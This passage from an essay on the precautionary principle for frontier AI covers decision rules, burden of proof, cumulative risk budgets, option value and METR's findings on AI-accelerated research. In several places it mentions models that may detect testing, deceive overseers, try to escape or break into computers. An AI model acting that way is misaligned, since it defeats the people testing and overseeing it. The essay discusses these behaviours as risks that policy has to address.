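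They also quote opponents of AI regulation alongside people who resisted action on tobacco and climate change, and ask readers to guess who said what. The quotations are hard to tell apart. The similarity shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it is one in the case of AI, because someone who rightly opposed restrictions on 5G would use the same words.

In their better argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, such as by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation limits how they go about it, such as by making them register models, admit outside assessors and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing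 evidence. They list 15 process rules, most of which require developers to document something. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted incident reporting.

The two camps have since moved closer together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harms. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that expert disagreement is a reason to generate it faster. The laws that California and New York passed later in 2025 consist largely of process rules.

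Bengio and colleagues, who recommend no particular policy, call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Process rules ease this dilemma only if the evidence arrives before the disaster. Incident reports are useful if small failures come before large ones, as they have so far. But if the first serious failure of a much more capable system left no chance to recover, a regulator who had required only documentation would learn of the danger too late. The case for going beyond process rules therefore depends on how much warning people expect to get.

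### Sunstein's objection and proportionate remedies

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction. He reads it as requiring governments to regulate against any conceivable danger to people or nature, however thin the evidence and however expensive the rules. But regulation can create risks too. If a government blocks an AI model, patients may die because a drug arrives late, but if it allows the model, a terrorist may use it to make a pathogen. Sunstein adds that the weak version of the principle avoids this paralysis only because it is trivial, since no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions.

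The charge that the precautionary principle is trivial is the easier one to answer. Officials often treat a lack of certainty as a reason to wait, even if they never say that they require it. For years, governments disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease.

The economist Alan Randall answers the charge of paralysis by arguing that Sunstein has picked an unusually extreme version of the principle. Most formulations apply only to severe threats, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that this isn't enough, because however high we set the standard of evidence, the contradiction returns if the harmful effects of the precaution also meet it. This is a real problem for AI, because it is credible that a country that stopped development on its own would leave a dangerous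 technology to a hostile rival.

Steel's solution is to define proportionality by two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. Suppose the version in question is "if there is credible evidence that a policy could lead to catastrophe, avoid that policy". The three demands that people make in the name of AI safety then come out differently:

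- Spending more on safety research is consistent, since it is hard to name a credible catastrophe that it would cause. Some safety research does make models more useful and so may speed up the race, but a funder can choose projects with this in mind.
- Requiring developers to show that a frontier model is safe before release is consistent if the checks take weeks or months. It becomes more doubtful if nobody can pass them for many years.
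- A halt by one country may well be inconsistent, because a hostile state could gain a decisive advantage. An international halt with reliable inspections would largely remove that danger. People who expect AI to save a great many lives would still call a long halt a catastrophe in its own right.

Efficiency also rules out stopping development if a cheaper precaution would work as well. Turner and Hartzell list four types of precaution: abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing its size, and preparing to repair the damage. A developer can compensate people whose data its agent has leaked, so repair is a reasonable part of the plan for break-ins. Extinction can't be repaired, so precautions against it have to work in advance.

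Randall also suggests that a good remedy both protects people and produces information, and that the more information it is likely to produce, the less evidence we should require before adopting it. This fits AI well. It favours inspections, and releases that begin with a few users, over a permanent ban. It also gives Casper and colleagues' process rules a place within the precautionary principle, as remedies that can be adopted on less evidence.

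Applying proportionality still requires a moral judgment. In *Precautionary Principle*, Munthe (2020) argues that both precaution and the lack of it have moral downsides, so any acceptable version of the principle must balance them. According to Druzin and colleagues, the European Commission holds that this balancing can't be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis. A regulator could therefore give people's health more weight than a company's profits, but she would also have to give weight to the patients waiting for a drug.

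Sunstein himself accepts a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for worst cases whose probability nobody can estimate. Druzin and colleagues argue that this rule would justify regulating AI to reduce the risk of extinction. Sunstein's objection therefore counts much less against special precautions for the few AI risks that could be catastrophic than against treating every AI risk as a reason to regulate.

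### The burden of proof and the Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to cause nuclear fusion in its nitrogen. If the reaction spread, it would burn the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could release it. On 16 July 1945 the American bomb project exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, in the Trinity test.

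Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. They found that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature. But they added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable".

By one standard, the physicists had met their burden of proof, because they had taken the danger seriously, identified how it could happen, and used well-understood physics to show why it probably wouldn't. By the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle they failed, because the people who wanted to explode the bomb decided in secret how much proof was enough, and the rest of humanity had no say. The main reason for hurrying had also weakened, since the project had begun out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and Germany had surrendered in May.

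AI developers would find it harder to produce a calculation like Bethe's, because he could rely on the laws governing how hot gas loses energy, and no known law limits what a more capable model will do. Developers could try to show that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that their safeguards would hold even if it acted to cause one. The first argument is convincing for a weak model, but for a strong one both arguments rely on tests that may miss what the model can do, especially if it can detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues point out that engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, whereas nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

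The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that shifting the burden of proof would require developers to show safety only up to some threshold. This is commonly misunderstood as a demand for certainty. However, if the threshold for the most capable systems were as strict as the one for aircraft, nobody could currently meet it, and the rule would in effect be a ban. Some advocates would welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban and acknowledge everything people would lose, rather than present it as a request for better testing.

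The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri describes a shared burden of proof. Those who want to regulate an activity must offer some evidence that it could do serious or irreversible harm. Those who want to carry it out must then supply the information others need to judge it. This suits AI better than putting the whole burden on either side. Developers know what they trained a model on and how it behaved in internal tests, and outsiders mostly don't. If critics alone had to prove the danger, a developer could protect its product by never looking for problems. Sharing the burden gives the developer a reason to look, because it can't get approval without the results.

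### Precaution and the freedom to innovate

Castro and McLaughlin, think-tank critics of precaution, believe that most new technologies do far more good than harm. They want governments to encourage innovation by default and deal with problems as they appear. Other critics add that many inventions that make life safer exist only because somebody took a risk, and that engineers learn by trial and error.

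Max More, a philosopher in the transhumanist movement to enhance human abilities through technology, turned this outlook into a rival "proactionary principle". More holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. Under his principle, anyone who proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof, and must count lost opportunities as well as direct costs and rely on science rather than popular fears.

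More and Steel disagree less than the names of their principles suggest. Both want measures proportionate to the danger, and under Steel's consistency requirement regulators must consider the harm a precaution might itself cause. They differ mainly about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. More's default works well for a photo-editing program, because its makers can correct a mistake in the next version. But trial and error is a poor argument for risking extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Under his default, critics must also prove a danger from evidence that the developers hold.

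Some historical evidence also supports precaution. Steel examined cases that critics cite as excessive precaution and found that in many of them, governments had not regulated at all. Where they had, the rules were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. Delays in responding to real dangers, by contrast, often did serious and lasting harm. He attributes this to a political bias, since the gains from a risky activity are often immediate and go to influential people, while the harms are uncertain or far away. The gains and harms of frontier AI closely follow this pattern.

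The record may slightly understate the critics' case. People who die because regulation delayed a medicine seldom know the cause, so historians can easily overlook them. Castro and McLaughlin are also right that most AI products pose no credible threat of catastrophe. Making the developer of a spelling checker prove that it can't cause one would waste time, and neither the Rio version nor Hopster's would require it.

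## Precaution as a rule for decisions

Steel and More both leave regulators to judge which precautions are proportionate to a danger. Some philosophers have tried to replace that judgment with an exact rule for choosing between options based on their possible outcomes. A company or a minister would find such a rule harder to bend, and critics could use it to check whether precaution is consistent.

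### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A regulator who uses it has to rank the outcomes but needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Maximin is absurd as a rule for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is better, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15. The economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin would make someone with a terrible job in New York turn down a wonderful one in Chicago because the plane there might crash.

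Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to special cases. Under his "core" precautionary principle, which borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, people should use maximin only if:

- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options it rejects have outcomes they can't accept;
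- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. Homeowners don't much mind losing the premium, but they could not bear to lose the house.

Frontier AI meets most of these conditions fairly well. Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction range from 0 to 70% even after the most extreme answers are excluded, extinction is unacceptable to nearly everyone, and loss of control is a realistic possibility. But many people care a lot about the benefits AI could bring them. Stefánsson (2018) observed in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that most people who know about the catastrophic risks still happily endorse AI research, because they expect fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses.

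Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Extinction may well be one such outcome. But Rawls also required the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable, and that minimum is not acceptable to someone who will die next year without a new drug.

Whether AI meets the condition therefore depends on the precaution. If a developer delays a release by six months for testing, most people give up only small gains that they can easily do without. A permanent halt would deprive them of every treatment that only advanced AI could find. Gardiner's principle supports a short delay much better than it supports a halt.

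Maximin can also forbid a precaution because the precaution might fail. In an example from Hansson, a lake is dying and iron acetate might save it. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, though less than the death of the lake would. Maximin forbids the treatment, because the worst outcome is that the lake dies anyway and the animals suffer too. It would likewise forbid a halt on AI if a secret project could cause the same catastrophe just as soon, because people would then suffer the catastrophe and also have gone without new medicines.

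Hansson accepts this result for the lake. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, a rule that measures how far each outcome falls short of the best achievable in the circumstances. Suppose the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the treatment as a loss of 5. If only the treatment can save the lake, doing nothing produces a regret of 7. If the treatment makes no difference, using it produces a regret of 5. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which here is treatment. It would also support an AI halt that might fail, provided that the catastrophe would be bad enough. But a regulator would then have to put numbers on extinction and on delayed medicines, which maximin does not require.

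### Putting catastrophe first

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a different rule in 2021. It ranks options first by their chance of catastrophe and considers everything else only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Philosophers call this a "lexical" ranking. Suppose a government has four options for a new AI system, with these invented figures:

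| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 3% | 100 |
| Release after six months of testing | 1% | 95 |
| Release after five years of testing | 1% | 60 |
| Halt indefinitely | 0.9% | 5 |

The halt still carries some risk because other developers might ignore it. The lexical rule requires the halt, since its 0.9% chance of catastrophe is the lowest. If a halt were impossible, the rule would require six months of testing rather than five years, because the risks are equal and the shorter delay has greater benefits. Someone who maximised expected value would give up 90 points of benefit to cut the risk by the last 0.1 percentage points only if they counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than 90,000 points.

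The rule always gives priority to the lower chance of catastrophe, so it never contradicts itself in the way Sunstein feared. It satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity, the assumption that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for a good enough chance of something better. Daniel Steel and Bartha extended the rule to several dangers at once in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023). A government that spent its whole safety budget on AI could break the extended rule by neglecting pandemics.

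Steel and Bartha concede that the rule may not be quite right in theory, but defend it as a good enough approximation that is likely to work better in practice than a method that requires precise probabilities. Users still have to know which option has the lower chance of catastrophe, and for AI that is often disputed. Two governments could both put survival first and still disagree about a unilateral halt, because one thinks it would prevent a catastrophe and the other thinks it would leave the technology to a reckless rival.

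### Stefánsson's trilemma

In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson argues that anyone who follows a lexical rule must accept one of three defects: trivial differences become enormously important, they may choose in circles, or they sometimes have no permissible choice.

His main example is a government deciding whether to lock down early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The government counts 10,000 additional patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, and it decides that the economic gain justifies staying open. Then the least trusted expert arrives late and predicts 10,000. His prediction is only one patient above the earlier maximum, but he might be right, so the lexical rule now forbids staying open, however large the economic gain.

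The government could reply that the boundary is vague, so no single patient turns a tolerable outcome into a catastrophe. It would then accept one more patient in return for a large enough economic gain, then another on the same terms. Eventually it would reach a clearly catastrophic number, which the rule ranks below the original policy. The government could avoid this circle by refusing to choose wherever the boundary is unclear, but it would then be paralysed.

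California's SB 53 sets a boundary of this kind at 50 deaths or serious injuries. The boundary does little harm in a law about publishing safety plans. But under a lexical rule, it would mean that a large enough benefit could justify risking 50 deaths, while no benefit could justify any additional risk of 51.

Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that extinction differs in kind from near-extinction, so there may be a natural boundary between them. However, the same problem arises with probabilities. Before the physics laboratory CERN first ran its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics such as the German biochemist Otto Rössler warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. Courts dismissed lawsuits against the project, and CERN pointed out that nature had already produced similar collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead. But nobody could be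 absolutely certain that Rössler was wrong, and a lexical rule would have required cancelling the experiment for that reason alone.

An obvious remedy is to ignore risks below some tiny probability, but a sharp limit would let a second dissenting professor force CERN to cancel by raising its risk estimate only slightly. If the limit is vague, the rule can again rank options in a circle. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a larger economy in return for a slightly higher chance of extinction, then repeatedly improving the offer while raising the risk. Each offer looks better than the one before, but the total risk eventually becomes plainly intolerable. A government that considers AI releases one at a time could likewise find each one worthwhile even as the total risk grows too high.

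Despite these objections, Stefánsson allows that people in a hurry, with poor information, might do better with the lexical rule than with a cost-benefit analysis they can't complete. The rule is much harder to defend when it means giving up a very large benefit to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

### Precaution with trade-offs

Most defenders of precaution accept that a large enough benefit can justify a small increase in the risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018) proves that this moderate position has its own problems.

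One way to make precaution moderate is to ignore small differences in risk. Suppose a developer can release one of three versions of a model, with a 1%, 1.4% or 1.8% chance of catastrophe, and each riskier version is much more useful. If the developer ignores differences below half a percentage point, it will prefer the 1.4% version to the 1% version, and the 1.8% version to the 1.4% version. But the gap between 1% and 1.8% is too large to ignore, so it must prefer the 1% version to the 1.8% version. These preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers C to B and B to A should also prefer C to A.

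Another way is to allow any option whose risk stays below a fixed threshold. This avoids the circle, but a regulator who considers chemicals separately could approve every one in a set that she would have to reject as a whole, even if the chemicals don't interact. To rule this out, she would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever ask her to approve, which is impossible.

Both results apply only where people can at least compare how likely the outcomes are. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected on related grounds to earlier proofs by Martin Peterson, arguing that precaution matters most when people can't compare the likelihoods or the values at stake. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, replies that the contradictions Peterson derived still arise when some of these comparisons are impossible. One of Stewart's examples of an uncertain choice is slowing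 AI research, which might help prevent extinction or might delay better lives for millions.

His simplest contradiction arises for a rule that treats two options as equally acceptable whenever they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Such a rule can't favour the option that is better in every other respect. The lexical rule avoids this contradiction because it lets other benefits break the tie, but Stewart also extends Peterson's result about rules that permit some trade-offs.

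A less strict rule gives bad outcomes extra weight but not absolute priority. Buchak recommends this for climate policy in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, so that governments still consider what precautions cost. In the earlier example, everyone's life was worth 8 without a new AI system and 9 with it, and multiplying the outcomes by their probabilities made the gamble worthwhile up to an 11% risk of extinction. Squaring the probability of surviving, which is one simple way to give extinction more weight, lowers that limit to about 6%.

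*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the best reason for such caution is concern about bad outcomes, and that ignorance of their probabilities is a weaker one. If that is right, people could reasonably stay cautious about AI even if they knew the exact chance of catastrophe. This approach also has no threshold at which one more patient or one more professor changes the decision. However, it requires probabilities and agreement on how much extra weight to give the worst outcomes.

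### Aaronson's 2% limit

Some people prefer to name the highest risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did this in *Should GPT exist?*, which he wrote in February 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name alludes to the scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge. Aaronson said his own parameter might be as high as 2%.

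Some readers took the 2% figure for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it was the risk he would accept. He separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even without AI.

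The reward Aaronson had in mind was knowledge that AI might deliver, such as an explanation of what came before the Big Bang. But a truck driver in Minnesota may not want that knowledge enough to risk his life for it. A Faust parameter describes one person's attitude to risk, so Aaronson's can't justify endangering anyone else.

Häggström declines to name his own limit but places it far below the current risk, which he estimates at more than 10%. He also warns developers against applying a limit like Aaronson's separately to each release. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, the same reasoning would seem to permit another 2% for GPT-6, and then for each new version of Claude and Gemini. Aaronson's 2% was the total risk he would accept for the whole reward, and applying it to each release would let the combined risk exceed that limit.

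### How small risks accumulate

Suppose each release has probability p of causing a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Humanity then survives n releases with probability (1 − p)^n, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Risk per release | Total after 10 releases | After 21 | After 35 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.3% | 34.6% | 50.7% | 86.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
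| 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

If each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all falls below one half at the 35th release. If each carries a 0.1% risk, the cumulative risk passes Aaronson's 2% limit at the 21st, although each release is far below it. Several companies each release several models a year, so reaching 21 or 35 releases would not take long.

The assumption of a constant risk may be too pessimistic, because each safe release is evidence that releases are harmless. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every release carries a 4% risk and a 50% chance that none carries any. The first release then has an average risk of 2%, but the total risk over 35 releases is about 38%, compared with 51% if the risk stayed at 2%. However, later models will be more capable, so their risks could rise even if earlier releases were safe.

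Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that risks that accumulate are a general problem for precautionary principles. Dangers serious enough to require precaution usually build up over time, so a principle applied to one decision at a time will seldom require any. She concludes that a useful principle has to constrain a series of decisions. But such a principle can encourage people to delay precautions, because its threshold is vague and no single risky step seems to cross it.

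People also tend to ignore risks they have already survived. After 20 safe releases that each carried a 0.1% risk, a developer can truthfully say that the next one adds only 0.1%, and it can say the same after 200. But permitting all 200 at the start would mean accepting a total risk of about 18%.

Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI. A regulator who considers one release on its own will probably approve it, because the added danger is tiny and the benefits may be large. The same regulator will probably want caution if she considers all the releases together. The precautionary principle does not specify whether she should consider releases individually or together. Vredenburgh thinks that politicians' habits will decide this, and their short-sightedness about climate change makes her pessimistic.

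The precautionary principle doesn't specify whether a regulator should assess each AI release separately or the series as a whole, but there is a good reason to assess the series. A regulator who approves every release one by one ends up permitting the whole series, whether or not she ever assessed it, and the people at risk are exposed to all of it. She should therefore assess together at least the releases she can reasonably foresee.

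### A fixed budget for risk

The most direct remedy is to set a limit on total risk and subtract each release's risk from it. A 2% limit divided evenly among 100 releases would allow about 0.02% for each. To keep the total below 2% indefinitely, the shares would have to shrink, for instance to 1% for the first release, 0.5% for the second and so on, which would leave about 0.002% for the tenth. A similar proposal for existential risk would hold each generation to a smaller share of a finite risk budget than the one before.

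A risk budget makes it harder for a regulator to ignore the risk from earlier releases. But she might then refuse the 21st model even though it is no more dangerous than the 20 she approved, and much more useful. She could avoid this by reserving part of the budget for valuable systems, such as one that could find new antibiotics, and refusing trivial products early on. She would also need to revise the budget when evidence showed that earlier releases had been safer or more dangerous than she thought.

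Measurement is a harder problem, because nobody can distinguish a model with a 0.02% chance of causing extinction from one with a 0.1% chance when estimates for AI as a whole differ by tens of percentage points. A developer that estimated its own risk would also have a strong incentive to choose the smaller figure. Regulators would probably have to limit things they can observe instead, such as how far a new model's abilities exceed those of the last one, or how many times agents have escaped their restrictions. These are crude substitutes, since a model could be dangerous without showing any of these signs.

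A single body also needs to control the risk budget. If ten developers each allowed themselves a 2% risk, the total would be about 18%. If they shared one budget on a first-come basis, each would rush to release its models before the others used it up. An auction would remove the rush but give the richest companies the right to endanger everyone. A public regulator could instead review all the companies' plans for the next few years together and decide in advance what evidence would make it stop the planned releases.

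Such a review needn't rest on a single decision rule. *There is no core to precaution* argues, against Gardiner, that no such rule can capture precaution and that several different practices used in navigation match our intuitions better. For AI, the practices could include independent risk estimates, limits on what a new model may do at first, and a duty to reconsider earlier approvals after an accident.

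Without an agreed limit, it may take an accident to persuade politicians to act. Vredenburgh warns regulators against counting on this. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would use the victims as a mere means to protect others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change policy but not so bad that nobody could recover.

A national regulator could keep its own companies within a risk budget but could not control the total risk. If the United States and China each allowed 2%, everyone in both countries would face a risk of almost 4%. Only a body with authority over both countries could keep the total risk within the budget, and neither government has agreed to create one.

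## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Maximin and the lexical rule give catastrophe special treatment, and a critic can reject both as too timid. Economists have another argument for caution, which applies even to someone who cares only about expected value. Someone who takes an irreversible action gives up the chance to change course based on what they learn later.

Suppose a government can log an ancient forest now or leave it standing. If it leaves the forest and later discovers that the timber is worth more than the wildlife, it can log then. If it logs and later discovers the opposite, it can't get the forest back for centuries. Comparing the average benefits of logging and preservation misses this difference because it treats either choice as final. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States and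 Claude Henry in France independently published versions of this argument in 1974.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system will be useful for two years. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 each year. If it is unsafe, it causes a total harm of 100, and nobody can stop that harm once the system is in use. The chance that it is unsafe is 10%.

Deploying it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8. Never deploying it is worth 0, so the release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the developer could find out for certain whether the system is safe by testing it for a year, it would then deploy a safe system for the remaining year and scrap an unsafe one. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, so it is better than deploying now, even though deployment looks worthwhile and the developer has no special dislike of risk.

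The result depends on the harm being irreversible. If the developer could withdraw an unsafe system after the first year, with only half the damage done, deploying now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50, or 13. Releasing the system and watching what happened would then be better than waiting.

The value of waiting also depends on how much the testing reveals. Suppose a year of testing has probability q of showing whether the system is safe, and otherwise shows nothing. If it shows nothing, deploying for the remaining year is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so the developer would scrap the system. Waiting is therefore worth 9q, which exceeds the 8 from deploying now only if q is greater than 8/9, or about 89%. A test with a 75% chance of settling the question would not justify the delay.

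The requirement is strict largely because the delay uses up half the system's useful life. Suppose the same total benefit of 20 were spread over ten years, at 2 a year. After an inconclusive year of testing, deployment would still be worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 100, or 6.2, and after a conclusive one it would be worth 16.2. Waiting would then be the better choice if q exceeded 18%. The shorter the delay is relative to the technology's useful life, the lower the chance of a conclusive result needed to justify waiting.

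The value of waiting also depends on the starting risk. In the two-year case, even a perfect test is worth waiting for only if the chance that the system is unsafe exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. At 5%, deploying now would be worth 14 and waiting at most 9.5.

### Sunstein's two principles

Cass Sunstein accepts a principle for irreversible harm based on option value, although he has criticised the strong precautionary principle for forbidding everything. Under his principle, regulators who are uncertain about the timing and likelihood of an irreversible loss should be willing to pay something to keep their options open. In the two-year example with a perfect test, they should pay up to 1. If the test cost more than that, they should let the developer go ahead.

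Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm is based on how bad the worst outcome would be. Both this principle and the one for irreversible harm apply to human extinction, but they often apply to different cases. The loss of a rare beetle species is irreversible but hardly a catastrophe. Society could recover from a pandemic that killed ten million people, even though it would be a catastrophe.

The principle for irreversible harm supports waiting only if regulators will learn something during the delay or be better able to act after it. The principle for catastrophic harm can justify precautions even if nobody expects to learn anything, but its defenders have to explain why terrible outcomes deserve extra weight. Advocates of AI safety who appeal to irreversibility therefore need to say what they expect to learn during a delay.

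### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

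In simplified form, a sector should switch when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the total future loss if it can't. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with μ starting at 20%, λ at 5% and η at 50%. The chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology is then about 0.5% in the first year. They set the damage at one to five times a sector's output.

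With these figures, their equations give the following shares of the economy that should have switched to a new technology that improves by 2.6% or 3.8% a year, when the old one improves by 2%.

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of one | Share switched, slower technology | Share switched, faster technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
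| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Acemoglu and Lensman reach the seemingly paradoxical conclusion that people should eventually adopt the better technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Its benefits also grow so much over time that a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, however, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

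Private firms would switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the new technology, or letting low-risk sectors adopt it freely while keeping it out of dangerous ones until it has a better record.

The 40 or 60 years until full adoption shouldn't be read as a forecast or a recommendation. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% starting risk by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, and they stress how uncertain such values are. They also measure damage by lost output, which works better for a cyberattack than for extinction.

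Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast however few sectors adopt the technology. People can therefore learn a lot at little risk by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early adoption might speed up learning. In that case, it could be best to try the technology in a few sectors first. They add that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse.

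### What people can learn by waiting

Before releasing a model, developers can test whether it helps novices make a pathogen, deceives its overseers or tries to escape. They can learn little this way about how years of relying on chatbots affect schoolchildren, or what happens when millions of agents from different companies deal with one another. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* calls the choice between "AI or no AI" a false dilemma and recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while it is still possible to limit them. This is sensible for schools and workplaces, but less helpful for a system that might escape from the experiment.

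People may also need a fairly advanced model before they can learn anything about its dangers. In September 2026 Amodei called the pause that campaigners had demanded in 2023 premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports Amodei's reason, which was that the 2023 models couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people. He compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

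If he is right, q was low in 2023 and is much higher now that models deceive people and break into computer systems. A pause in 2023 could still have given governments time to train inspectors and write rules, since that work depends less on what models can do. His argument is also limited because the most informative model to study is the one most like the dangerous one. A developer that keeps building models to learn more may therefore build the dangerous one before it has learned enough.

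Waiting can also reduce a danger without revealing whether it existed. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Suppose a year's work on safeguards cut the chance that the system in the two-year example is unsafe from 10% to 1%, without showing whether it had been unsafe before. Deploying it for the second year would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9, which is better than deploying it now. The delay would be worthwhile only if the safeguards reduced the risk below about 1.8%.

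None of this happens if a developer merely stops and then resumes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for a slowdown and adds that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". A proposal for delay is much stronger if it names the experiments people would run and the results that would end the delay.

### When progress outpaces testing

Faster AI progress may leave developers less time to learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration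 to help from AI itself.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to grade. But METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, and it found no bottleneck to progress.

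Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, considers what a doubling would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If training compute isn't growing any faster, Cotra reasons, software improvements must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and only labour has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Further improvements also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess is that labour is now sped up ten times. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

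This makes delay both more urgent and potentially more productive. At twice the old pace, the models in a six-month safety study are as outdated by the end as those in a year-long study used to be. But if AI helped safety researchers as much as Cotra thinks it helps their colleagues, each could do about five years' work in a six-month pause. That is optimistic, because AI helps most with tasks that are easy to grade, and deciding whether a model is safe isn't one of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the METR post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. If they are right, each month of testing may reveal less than it used to.

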